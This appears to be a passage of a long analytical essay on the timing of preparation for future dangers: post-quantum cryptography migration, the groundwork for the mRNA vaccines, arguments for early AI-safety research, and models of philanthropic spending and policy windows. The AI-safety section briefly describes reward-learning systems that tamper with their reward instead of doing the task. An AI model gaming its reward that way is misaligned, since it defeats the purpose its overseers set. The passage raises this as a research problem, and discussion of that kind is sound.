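Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break widely used cryptographic keys have fallen quickly. The *qubits* that store a quantum computer's information make frequent errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into each reliable logical one. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that breaking a common size of RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, cut this by a factor of more than twenty with the same assumptions about the hardware, but with a longer run. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that breaking elliptic-curve keys would take still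 fewer. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives a much lower figure for RSA, using a kind of qubit designed to suppress one type of error.

| Estimate | What it breaks | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
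| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The last row assumes different hardware, so it doesn't continue the trend in the earlier rows. Designs that need fewer qubits often run more slowly. The slower speed matters little for stored secrets, since someone who has kept a recording for ten years can wait another week to read it.

*Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, puts the largest quantum computers of 2026 at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits. Gidney's design needs about 750 times as many, and those qubits would have to work together reliably. But *z* can shrink without better hardware, as it did between 2019 and 2025. Outsiders may not see this happen. Babbush and colleagues withheld the details of their method to avoid helping attackers, and published a mathematical proof that the method had the properties they claimed.

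The replacement, *post-quantum cryptography*, uses problems that no known quantum method solves efficiently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. Most organisations could do little more than plan and experiment during those eight years, because they needed to know which methods everyone else would use. *PQC for Engineers* (2024), a draft guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), warns that even after the methods are chosen, engineers must assess the options and deal with different key sizes and processing times.

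*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), NIST's draft timetable, would discourage the common 2048-bit RSA keys after 2030 and forbid all RSA after 2035. NIST had earlier planned to forbid these weaker keys from January 2031. According to an extract reproduced by NAESB, a standards board for the North American energy industry, NIST dropped that plan so that organisations could keep using the keys while they moved to post-quantum signatures.

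*Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), a White House executive order issued in June, gave the most sensitive civilian federal systems until the end of 2030 to change how they establish keys and until the end of 2031 to change their signatures. The previous target for the whole government was 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). Other federal systems still have until then, according to *NIST IR 8547* (2024), an online guide to the timetable with later updates. European Union countries plan to complete the change for high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and for as many systems as feasible by 2035.

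Mosca's inequality shows what these dates assume. If a message sent on the last day of 2030 must stay secret for ten years, the American deadline protects it only if nobody has a code-breaking machine before the end of 2040. For a system that changes at the end of 2035, the same must hold until the end of 2045.

Encryption on the web has changed much faster than this. Cloudflare, a network company that carries traffic for many websites, reported in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) that post-quantum encryption protected most of the human traffic it handled. By April 2026 the share was above 65%, according to Cloudflare (2026). A few browser makers and network companies can switch millions of users with a software update, so we can infer little from this figure about hospitals or power stations. Cloudflare also describes slower progress on the links between an organisation's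 own sites.

Signatures are further behind. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) concludes that organisations can change their key exchange now at little cost, but that proving identity and reaching devices with weak radio links remain hard. Some industrial controllers are too old to run the new methods. Google and Cloudflare both aim to finish the whole change, including signatures, in 2029. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019, so it will have taken ten years, even with unusual expertise and control over its own systems. The eight years in the example therefore look optimistic for an ordinary company.

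Security Boulevard's *Google Aggressively Targets 2029 to Migrate Fully to PQC* (2026) quotes a blog post in which Google gives priority to digital signatures, although it says the threat to them is in the future. That makes sense if signatures take longer to migrate.

Starting early is risky here too, because the replacement may itself be weak. In 2022 researchers used ordinary computers to break SIKE, a post-quantum candidate. In July 2026 the designers of another candidate, HAWK, withdrew it after a published attack, although it had survived two rounds of evaluation. Engineers reduce this risk by combining a new method with an old one, so that an attacker has to break both. They also design systems so that they can swap methods quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026) describes this ability as central to Google's plan. If an organisation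 spends years finding out where it uses encryption and making it replaceable, that work is useful whichever method survives.

### The groundwork for the 2020 vaccines

Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Within two days the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. In December regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine and a similar one from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech.

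Both vaccines use *messenger RNA* (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Here the protein is the *spike*, which a coronavirus uses to enter cells. The immune system learns to attack the spike without being exposed to the virus. Researchers had spent three decades solving the problems that prevented such vaccines.

| Year | Step | Main purpose at the time |
|---|---|---|
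| 1990 | Researchers inject mRNA into mice, whose muscle cells make the protein | Gene therapy |
| 2005 | Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman alter a building block of mRNA so that it provokes less inflammation | New treatments and an HIV vaccine |
| 2013 | Barney Graham, Jason McLellan and colleagues stabilise a surface protein of RSV, a respiratory virus | A vaccine for infants and older people |
| 2016 | Researchers map the spike of a coronavirus that causes colds | Understanding coronaviruses |
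| 2017 | Two small changes hold the spike of the MERS coronavirus in shape | A vaccine against MERS and related viruses |
| 2018 | Regulators approve the first RNA drug delivered in tiny fatty particles | A rare inherited nerve disease |

The work on the spike took several steps, each dependent on the one before. A spike changes shape when it fuses with a cell, and the best antibodies recognise the shape it has beforehand. The RSV work had shown why that shape mattered. Researchers then needed a detailed map of a coronavirus spike before they could decide where to change it, and the two changes they made to the MERS spike in 2017 also worked in the new virus. The mRNA and the fatty particles were developed in parallel, but a vaccine needed all three.

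Some of the thirty years were avoidable. Karikó struggled for much of the 1990s to win grants, and more support might have brought her discovery forward, so thirty years is an upper limit on the lead time. Still, no government could have ordered all of the research in January 2020 and expected to have it by December, because nobody would have known in advance which experiments would succeed.

The steps taken in 2020 were easier to speed up. Companies overlapped stages of testing that they normally ran in turn, and governments paid for factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The trials were also large, with 30,000 volunteers in Moderna's and about 44,000 in Pfizer's, so enough people caught the disease within months to show a difference between the vaccine and a placebo. But adding volunteers could not shorten the three or four weeks between doses, or the two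 months of follow-up after the second dose that American regulators wanted for at least half of the volunteers.

Few of the people who did the groundwork were preparing for a pandemic. Weissman wanted a vaccine against HIV, BioNTech's founders were mainly interested in cancer, and the fatty particles came from work on other diseases. The closest to pandemic preparation were the MERS research and a 2013 grant to Moderna from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which wanted rapid protection against unknown infections. Work with several possible uses is less likely to be wasted, because its value doesn't depend on any one danger arriving. But the history is less helpful for judging whether a planner in 1990 or 2005 could have picked out the research that a pandemic would later require.

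Early work that failed is also easy to overlook. Researchers have sought an HIV vaccine since the 1980s without success. The German company CureVac had worked on mRNA since 2000, but it did not alter the molecule as Karikó and Weissman had, and its first coronavirus vaccine was only about 48% effective. The pandemic also happened to come from a coronavirus, after SARS and MERS had drawn attention to that family. The spike research would have been much less useful against a virus from a neglected family.

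The world would have had COVID-19 vaccines even without mRNA. On 30 December 2020 Britain authorised the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which used a harmless virus to carry the instructions, and China approved one from Sinopharm made from killed coronavirus, a much older technique. The mRNA vaccines were generally more effective in trials and arrived a few weeks earlier. The mRNA groundwork should be credited with those advantages and the lives they saved, a large benefit but smaller than that of having any vaccine at all.

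### Research that can begin without later information

Work on mRNA could start decades before 2020 because it did not depend on knowing which virus would come, but designing the COVID-19 vaccine had to wait for the virus's genetic sequence. In 2015 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a similar distinction for AI safety on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He was answering readers who accepted that advanced AI might become dangerous but saw no point in working on the problem yet. These readers asked what Alan Turing would have proposed if he had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945, and suggested that he might have told people to keep their punch cards in a locked box.

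Alexander agreed that nobody could yet write the code to control a future AI, but he thought researchers could instead study problems that affect broad classes of minds. For example, any system that learns by seeking a reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to do the task. Rats and people with electrodes in the brain's reward centres behave in much this way, pressing a button thousands of times an hour to stimulate them. Anybody could manipulate a system that chooses by formal calculation if they promised it a vast reward with a tiny probability. A machine may also follow the words of an instruction but miss its meaning.

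He would have been very surprised if future AI used neither reward learning nor formal calculation. Developers still use reward learning to train leading systems in 2026, so that part of his guess has held. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was possible and should start at once.

Alexander compared such research to physics done long before anyone needs it. If people built very fast spaceships in 2100 and had to exceed the speed of light by 2120, they would be glad to know relativity already instead of spending half of those twenty years discovering it. The comparison works only if the early theory turns out to be the right one.

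The Turing example is less favourable to Alexander's critics than it first seems. In 1945 the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote a secret report on the theory of ciphers, and he published a revised version in 1949. He proved that nobody can break a message encrypted with a random key as long as the message, provided the sender uses the key only once and keeps it secret. This remains true even against a quantum computer. Shannon could prove it in 1945 because it doesn't depend on the machine that does the encrypting. But general results can last for decades without helping much with the problem that people eventually face. Shannon's theorem did little to prevent hacking, which mostly exploits faulty software and stolen passwords.

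Alexander also gave reasons not to leave everything to people who will know more. Later evidence may mislead them, because a design that behaves well while it is weak may fail once it is strong. Evolution, for example, never protected animals' brains against heroin, because no animal could make heroin until humans did. This is a reply to Hanson's argument for learning from systems in use, and it would apply even if AI developed gradually. Alexander added that progress might be too fast for trial and error, and that some problems take a long time to solve. Philosophers had spent 345 years discussing how to weigh tiny chances of vast rewards, while the median expert expected human-level AI in 25. Those 345 years are weaker evidence than they seem that the work must be done in sequence, since few of those philosophers were trying to build anything that needed an answer.

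The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in the same year that starting too late would be far worse than starting too early. On its own, this argument is too broad, because it would justify early work on any sufficiently terrible danger, however unlikely the work was to be useful. If a project costs 10 and has a 0.5% chance of saving 1,000, its expected saving is only 5, so it is a poor investment. MIRI acknowledged that effort is more likely to be misdirected when work starts earlier. It also expected early work to attract researchers and improve their understanding of alternative approaches.

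MIRI's more distinctive reason for starting early was that progress might speed up just as AI became dangerous. Systems that automate science could also automate AI research, a single insight might solve several problems at once, and success would attract money. Safety research might grow too, but MIRI doubted that it would keep pace. That would leave less time between learning what advanced AI looks like and needing protection from it.

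Researchers can compare that interval with the lead time. Suppose they expect to learn the important details eight years before the threat date, and their work has a lead time of six years. They can wait for the details before starting. But if progress runs three times as fast as they expected, the eight years shrink to about two years and eight months, and work that starts only when the details are clear will be more than three years late. They then have to start some of the work before they know the details, or go without the protection.

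Starting early helps only if the work is still relevant when it is needed. If each of five successive steps has an independent 0.8 chance of remaining relevant, the chance that all five do is only 0.33, compared with 0.8 for the first step alone. This is a reason to start a long chain of research with its most general part, and to leave the parts that depend on a particular design until that design is known.

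Early work is worthwhile when it takes a long time and its relevance does not depend on details still unknown. Alexander's examples meet the second condition more clearly than the first. A study of why learning systems tamper with their rewards could apply to many designs, unlike a conscience written in 2015 for a machine built in 2075, which would probably fit none. How long such studies take is much less certain. If Ord's figure of a couple of years is typical, researchers could have waited for better information, unless the speed-up that MIRI feared left them less time than that.

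## Money, skills and people that grow

A team that starts a six-year project eight years before the threat date finishes in time and gains little by starting earlier. Recruiting benefits more from an early start, because people who join in the first year can bring in others in the second. The value of other things that grow, such as money and skills, also depends on how long they have been growing.

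### The growth rule

One unit invested in something that grows at a yearly rate *g* becomes (1 + *g*)^*t* units after *t* years, and one unit saved at an interest rate *r* becomes (1 + *r*)^*t*. The investment is better than saving only while *g* is larger than *r*, and few things grow quickly for long.

Suppose the funder in the invented example uses the budget of 100 to build up a community of researchers. The community grows by 15% a year for ten years and then stops, because nearly everyone likely to join has joined. The funder could instead save the money at 4%.

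| Year | Community | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 201 | 122 |
| 10 | 405 | 148 |
| 30 | 405 | 324 |
| 40 | 405 | 480 |

The community is still ahead in year 30, but its lead was largest in year 10 and disappears in about year 36. If the funder could turn the community back into money in year 10 and save the money at 4%, they would have 886 by year 30. This can work with a fundraising campaign, since it produces money, but not with a group of virologists.

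If the danger comes in year 5, the community has only doubled. That is still better than the savings, provided the funder gets a warning and everyone can switch to direct work immediately. If newcomers need three years of training, the usable community in year 5 is only as large as the whole community was in year 2, or 132. With no warning, neither plan protects anybody, while direct work at the start would have provided 80 units.

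The earlier comparison with logarithmic returns and other people's work gives a similar result. Without a warning, building the community scores 0.092, which is better than saving (0.075) but worse than spending everything on direct work now (0.103). With a warning and an instant switch, building the community scores 0.25.

### Collapse and drift as discounts

A fund may go bankrupt, an organisation may close, and a field may go out of fashion. If the chance of this is *h* each year, the expected size after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t* times what it would otherwise be. The same formula applies to *value drift*, the tendency of people and institutions to move away from their original purpose, if a share *h* of the money or members turns to other purposes each year.

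If the annual risk *h* is 3%, the community's expected size in year 30 falls from 405 to 162, half of what riskless savings would provide. Even an annual risk of about 0.74% would cancel its lead over savings, because the risk continues for all thirty years while the growth lasts only ten. Cutting the risk from 3% to 1% raises the expected size from 162 to 299, so protecting the community can be worth as much as enlarging it.

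Savings have risks of their own. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that donors should probably value future people as much as present ones but should still discount the future, because humanity may die out, somebody may seize the money, its managers' values may drift, and the opportunities to do good may change. The discussion of the essay adds that splitting the money among several funds doesn't reduce the expected loss from seizure and drift. If each of a hundred funds has a 2% annual chance of being lost, about 55 will be left after thirty years, and the donor's expected return is 1.9% a year instead of 4%. Historical market returns don't include this loss, because they measure what shares earned regardless of who ended up owning them.

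### Training and organisations

Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project separates growth from *self-improvement*, by which he means a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. His examples include a university degree, better time management and political influence. People should generally acquire these early so they have longer to use them.

Suppose a year-long course makes a researcher 20% more productive. If the threat is thirty years away, she does the equivalent of 34.8 years of work before it arrives if she takes the course and 30 if she doesn't. If it is five years away, she does 4.8 years' worth with the course and 5 without it. The course increases her total work only if she has more than six years, so the possibility that the threat arrives in year 5 is a reason to skip it.

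In *Even if we can’t lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*, the career advice charity 80,000 Hours argues for much longer preparation. It imagines a memo in 2050 warning that AI smarter than humans will arrive within five years. Governments would then need experts, trusted advisers with concrete proposals, and organisations that already worked well, all of which the charity says take decades to build. The essay gives no evidence for that figure, and some kinds of expertise surely take less time, but five years does seem short for somebody to train, find a post and earn a minister's trust.

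*We need unhobbled donors*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to grants. Policymakers and journalists trust organisations with a track record, which takes years to establish, and groups that arrive early can shape what others campaign for. The essay concludes that giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late. This argument is more convincing for a new policy institute than for an organisation that already has more money than it can use.

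### Recruiting others

Ord expects much faster growth from recruiting than from saving. He thinks a movement can grow by more than 10% a year until it has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and that one early hour of this work could well produce a hundred hours later. A hundredfold return takes 33 years of uninterrupted growth at 15% a year, or about 18 years at 30%. It is therefore possible if growth is long or very fast, but neither of these rates would achieve it before a danger that comes in year 5.

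It also matters whether growth levels off. Ord describes an organisation that learns to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000, and then stays at the new level. He suggests treating such a change as self-improvement if the organisation will spend a long time at the plateau. Starting a year earlier then brings in one more year's income, or $1 million, but this benefit no longer compounds.

Ord also warns that a movement which grows too quickly may lose its focus, change its core values or become more likely to collapse. One reason is that faster growth raises the share of newcomers. If nobody leaves, 13% of the members of a field that grows by 15% a year have been there for less than a year, compared with half in a field that doubles every year. With more newcomers, experienced members have less time to correct each one's mistakes, and newcomers learn more of their habits from each other.

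Money can also attract people for the wrong reasons. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an EA Forum essay from December 2025, looks back at the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In early 2022 the movement suddenly had far more money. Members were beginning to discuss how this had changed its character, and one had written a post called "The Vultures Are Circling". The essay describes what the change felt like to members but doesn't measure how much less useful the average recruit became.

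### Research as something to join

Recruits need something to be recruited to. The EA Forum reader who thought Ord undersold early research made this point, and it limits how much of a field's effort can go into growth. Suppose growth depends equally on the share of people who recruit, *q*, and the share who do research that others want to join, 1 − *q*, so that

*g* = 0.6 × *q* × (1 − *q*).

If half of the people recruit, the field grows by 15% a year. If nine-tenths recruit, it grows by 5.4%, and if everyone does, it doesn't grow at all. These figures come from an invented formula, and real fields will differ, but any field whose recruits come for the research will reach a point where more recruiting slows its growth.

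The same reader, commenting on the Global Priorities Project essay, pointed out that somebody has to do the direct work eventually, and that early investigation isn't wasted if the researchers publish what they find. The reader also thought people should do what they are unusually good at, so a gifted AI researcher should probably do research and leave recruiting to a gifted speaker. On this view, a field can do some direct work early without slowing its growth much, which is also an assumption in Cotton-Barratt's growth model.

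### Trammell's model of patient and impatient funders

*Patient philanthropy* means investing money for a long time, perhaps a century or more, before giving it away. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020), the idea's best-known theorist, allows interest rates, discount rates and the cost of doing good to vary over time, and concludes that patient funders should mostly invest. The argument depends on how patient the other funders are.

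The simplest case has one funder. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, uses three quantities. The interest rate is *r*. The rate of time preference, *δ*, measures how much less the funder values a benefit for each year of delay. The third, *γ*, measures how quickly extra spending loses value as spending in a given year rises. The best plan is to spend a constant share of the remaining budget each year, equal to

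(*rγ* − *r* + *δ*) / *γ*.

With *r* at 4% and *γ* at 2, a funder with *δ* at 4% spends 4% of the fund a year, which equals the interest. A perfectly patient funder, with *δ* at zero, spends 2% and lets the fund grow. If *γ* is 1, the perfectly patient funder has no best plan, because lowering any positive spending rate improves the plan, but never spending is the worst choice.

A funder can add to *δ* the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make the savings useless. A 50% chance of catastrophe within twelve years is about 5.6% a year, and adding that raises the patient funder's rate from 2% to 4.8%.

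But few funders control all the money for a cause. The rest have to predict how other funders will respond, so the problem becomes a game. Trammell models two funders who pay for the same public good and differ only in their patience and the size of their budgets. Each sees what the other spends and can change plans at any time. In the equilibrium he considers most natural, the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, and the patient one spends nothing until then. By the patient funder's standards, the impatient one already spends too much early on, so any further money does more good later.

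His formulas show how long the patient funder waits. The results below assume that *r* is 4%, *γ* is 2, and the rates of time preference are 4% and zero.

| Patient funder's share of all the money | Years before the patient funder starts spending |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64 |
| 50% | 21 |
| 90% | 3 |

The impatient funder gains from moving first. Alone, it would spend 4% of its original budget every year forever. If there is also a patient funder with equal wealth, the impatient funder spends 7% a year for 21 years and leaves later spending to the patient one. Even a small difference in patience produces this division, although a larger difference changes the timing.

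Trammell also considers laws that make charitable funds pay out a minimum each year, such as a bill that two US senators introduced in 2021. He finds that for a patient funder with a tiny share of the money, such a rule can be almost as bad as confiscation, because it forces the funder to spend when the cause already has too much funding.

The game has other equilibria, including some that both funders would prefer, so they could do better by agreeing on a joint schedule. The model also assumes that the public good is equally useful in every year and that the interest rate never changes. The first assumption fails for a danger with a threat date. If the danger arrives in year 5, a funder with half of the money who planned to wait 21 years will have spent nothing.

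*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) questions investing now to give later, even for ordinary poverty relief. If a donor gives $10 billion to poor people now, they can invest it themselves and earn the same 7% a year. A donor who prefers to wait could reply that most of them wouldn't save all of it for their great-grandchildren, but would then have to justify overruling their choice. The objection matters less for dangers, because nobody can hand a share of a future vaccine to the people it will protect. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* raises a different difficulty, the lack of a simple model or measurement of how the cost of reducing risks to humanity's survival changes over time.

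### Cook and Corlouer's model of AI safety spending

Cook and Corlouer do include a threat date, as a probability distribution for the arrival of human-level AI. Their single funder has a stock of money, *M*, and spends amounts *x* on research and *y* on influence over AI developers. These build up a stock of useful research, *R*, and a stock of influence, *I*. With Cook's own guesses in place of the general symbols, the stocks change each year at the rates

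*M*′ = *rM* − *x* − *y*

*R*′ = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

*I*′ = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*.

The small exponents mean strongly diminishing returns, so doubling a year's spending on research produces only 1.23 times as much research. Research loses 3% of its value a year, and influence loses about half its value in under three years. Having influence makes it easier to gain more, but competition lowers *c* until influence costs fifty times as much as it did in 2015.

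A formula then combines research and influence into one measure of preparedness, and the S-shaped curve converts preparedness into a chance of success. The funder wants the highest average chance of success across possible arrival dates, discounted by 2% a year to account for other catastrophes.

High spending rates follow mainly from two of these assumptions. Returns diminish strongly within each year, so saving everything for one late burst is wasteful, and influence gets more expensive the longer the funder waits. A larger starting budget also favours faster spending.

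When arrival was likely by 2030, the best schedule did up to 39% better than spending 4% a year. The gain was under 2% when arrival was likely only by 2050 and safety was hard to achieve. Cook and Corlouer later varied nearly all the inputs at random and looked for one simple rule that did well on average. The best constant rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best rule that changed rate in 2030 was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. These figures seem a better guide for a very uncertain funder than the 35% from their most urgent case. They are still higher than the rate at which Cook and Corlouer thought the field was spending, which was at most 3%.

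The toy model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives lower spending rates. If human-level AI is likely within a decade, the recommended rate is 5% a year at first. If the median estimate for its arrival is a hundred years away, the recommended rate is zero for the first fifty. In both models, spending should be faster when the danger is closer, but how much faster differs widely between them.

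Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out other people's research, especially for late arrival dates. The model has about forty inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The part that deals with a warning is also flawed, because it uses an exponent of 0.3 for research spending before the warning and 0.05 after it, which makes the comparison between the two depend on the unit of money. Spending $100 million looks about 3 times as productive before the warning if the unit is a million dollars, and 100 times as productive if it is one dollar. The gains of 36% and 56% from a warning are therefore unreliable. The main results assume no warning, so they don't have this problem.

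A donor with 1% of the field's money should base its spending rate on what other funders are doing, rather than copy the best schedule for the whole field. Suppose the field should spend 12% this year. If everyone else is spending 3%, the small donor should spend everything, because the total will still be too low. If everyone else is spending 20%, the small donor should save everything. This is the division between early and late funders that Trammell found. The single-funder model is a better guide when one foundation dominates or the main funders coordinate.

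### Money, returns and forecasts since 2022

In a model published in October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that people connected with effective altruism had $32.3 billion, of which about $4 billion was for AI safety. More than half of the total, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He lost his fortune when FTX collapsed that November.

The assumption that savings would at first grow by 20% a year came from the growth of this wealth since 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's money, that growth would have been about 6–7% a year. According to Cook and Corlouer, slower growth lowers the best spending rate, but it stays above what the field was spending. Halving the starting budget cut their measure of success by 31%. The collapse also shows why past growth is a poor guide to expected growth, since a calculation made in October 2022 would have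 included the gains but none of the risk.

Funding from other sources has since grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to AI safety, security and building up the field. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Its grants against biological risks rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

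Coefficient Giving says it made the change mainly because its head of AI and biosecurity grants, like many experts, now expects transformative AI sooner, and because it expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready to use them well. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so the foundation considers money they receive today more valuable than money that arrives in two years. It has also sped up its own decisions, and approved an initial $10 million for an institute of mathematicians twelve days after the first conversation.

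The foundation is now limited mainly by staff time, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. It also funds higher salaries so that its grantees can compete for talent. When money grows much faster than the number of skilled people, each dollar buys less work, and someone who can train researchers may be worth more than another donor. But the fields now have to absorb newcomers quickly, which is the situation Ord warned about. Epoch AI, a research group the foundation supports, is roughly tripling its capacity. If that meant three times as many staff, two-thirds of them would be new.

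The return on savings is harder to judge. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* cites a 2025 report on how well shares have performed over 125 years, and donors who own shares in AI companies may hope for far more than the usual return. But many other potential donors work at those companies and own the same shares. Suppose a donor could give $1 million now, when everyone else gives $1 million in total. If the shares rise tenfold, the donor will have $10 million, but if everyone else's giving rises a hundredfold, the donor's share of the total will fall from a half to an eleventh. If each extra dollar does less good as total giving grows, the smaller gift now could easily do more good.

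In October 2022, the median Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2040, eighteen years away. Ord's median in 2026, for a somewhat different event, was twelve years away. In Cook and Corlouer's model, at medium difficulty, the best spending rate was about 12% a year when the median was eighteen years away and 30% when it was eight. The shorter forecast therefore points to faster spending, although the model's other inputs are also out of date.

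### Why growth also postpones direct work

If a field can grow, its members have reason to start growing it immediately and to put off direct work. In the first example, each unit of direct work the community does now means it can do about four fewer units ten years from now.

In Cook and Corlouer's second model, the funder has a growing stock of resources such as people, skills and trust, and can use them up on direct work that loses about 40% of its value each year. The stock grows by 40% a year at first, slowing to 20%. With a median arrival date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan used at most about 3% of the stock a year on direct work in the early years. With a median of 2030, it used 5–10%. In every case, the heaviest use began after the single most likely year of arrival, which Cook and Corlouer found understandable given how fast the stock was still growing. It is still a strange plan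 for protecting anyone, and it relies on growth that few communities could sustain. Their curve for arrival dates also gave very little probability to the next few years, which made early direct work look less useful than it might be.

A simple rule can show when to stop growing. Let *p* be the chance that the danger arrives this year, and *k* the yearly rise in the relevance factor. If every unit of work counts equally, postponing a unit of direct work for a year in favour of growth is worthwhile when

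(1 + *g*) × (1 − *h*) × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *k*) > 1.

In the invented example, relevance rises from 0.3 to 1 over thirty years, or about 4.1% a year. With a 3% yearly risk of collapse and a 2% yearly chance that the danger arrives, the left side is 1.14 while the community grows by 15% a year. When growth stops, the left side falls to 0.99 and direct work should begin. If *p* is 5.6%, which means an even chance that the danger arrives within twelve years, direct work should begin once growth drops below about 5% a year. It should begin sooner if hardly anyone else is preparing for an early arrival.

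## Knowledge among decision-makers before a crisis

Governments can ignore a field even after ten years of growth and good research. Ministers, officials and their scientific advisers usually decide what happens in an emergency, and they may have only days. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues) describes how a crisis shortens the time for decisions just as uncertainty rises. A minister who first hears of a remedy in the week she needs it can't find out whether it works or whether the public will accept it. She will probably rely on existing plans and on advisers who are using what they learned years before. Early work can therefore help by making decision-makers familiar with a danger and its remedies, even if nobody acts on it for a long time.

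### How a finding reaches a decision

A scientific finding usually takes years to reach ministers. Respected experts first have to examine and accept it. They then put it into university courses, official assessments, emergency exercises and plans, where officials learn about it. When a crisis much later makes a government willing to act, someone involved in the decision already knows what to propose.

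Knowledge can fail to reach decision-makers at any stage. Petridou and colleagues point out that specialists may know a great deal about a problem that a disaster exposes, while the most important decision-makers are hearing of it for the first time.

Familiarity also fades as people change jobs. Suppose 15% of the officials who attend a briefing leave their posts each year, and the chance that the government becomes ready to act is 10% a year. On average, a little over a third of those officials will still be in post when it does. If the knowledge is instead kept in courses and plans that lose 5% of it each year, about two-thirds will remain. A briefing is therefore a poor way to prepare for a distant danger unless somebody repeats it or records its contents in a lasting form, such as a course or plan.

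### Kingdon's policy openings

The best-known account of how governments become ready to act comes from a 1984 book on the US federal government by the political scientist John Kingdon. He described three "streams": the problems that officials are worrying about, the proposals that specialists are developing, and politics, including elections, public opinion and pressure from interest groups. He saw these as separate, rather than as steps in which officials notice a problem, compare the possible solutions and choose the best. Major change becomes possible when all three come together in a *policy window*, a short period in which officials care about a problem, have a workable proposal and have a motive to adopt it.

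Cairney (2018) explains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that preparation matters in Kingdon's account because attention jumps quickly from one problem to another, while a proposal for major change takes years or decades to develop. By the time the policy window opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". In *The opening of a policy window*, Crossley (2022) quotes a policy analyst Kingdon interviewed, who compared people who want change to surfers who must be ready to paddle before the big wave arrives.

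The proposal also has to become acceptable. In what Kingdon called "softening up", specialists and officials criticise an idea, change it and try it out on each other until enough of them can accept it. This work can begin before anyone knows when the policy window will open. Academics and analysts can do it, not just lobbyists. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) includes them among the people who promote new policies, often out of public view.

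Some policy windows are easier to predict than disasters. Cairney cites a study by Howlett in which elections were the most frequent source of policy windows in Canada. Governments can also shorten the softening period, in which a proposal gains acceptance, by copying a measure that another country has already tried. Waiting therefore does less harm when other countries are likely to go first, but if a danger reaches every country at once, none has a model to copy.

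An idea that is ready when a policy window opens is more likely to be adopted, even if it is wrong. Petridou and colleagues describe how George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate after the attacks of September 2001 to argue that Iraq had links to al-Qaeda and held weapons of mass destruction. The United States invaded in 2003, and both claims proved unfounded. A window can also close after producing little change. British politicians have enthusiastically supported "prevention", meaning help for people before their problems become serious, but Cairney and his co-authors found that the idea was often too vague for public services to carry out. Work done before a crisis is more likely to help if it produces specific measures.

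Kingdon's theory is better at explaining past decisions than at predicting new ones. Nobody can tell beforehand which disaster will change the political agenda, and Cairney complains that most studies use the theory superficially. He also describes exceptions, such as crises so severe that a government's established ideas, and the people who held them, lose their standing. Someone who has spent twenty years persuading the established experts may then find that those experts no longer have much influence.

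### Experiments with mayors and city departments

Researchers can't easily create a crisis to study, but they can test whether officials use evidence they are shown. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipalities.

In one study, 764 officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to see the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, although roughly a quarter didn't change theirs at all. They showed little sign of preferring results that confirmed their existing beliefs, but they gave too little weight to sample size. A Colombian study had nearly eleven times as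 many participants as a Jamaican one but influenced their estimates only 1.8 times as strongly, on a measure that should rise in proportion to sample size.

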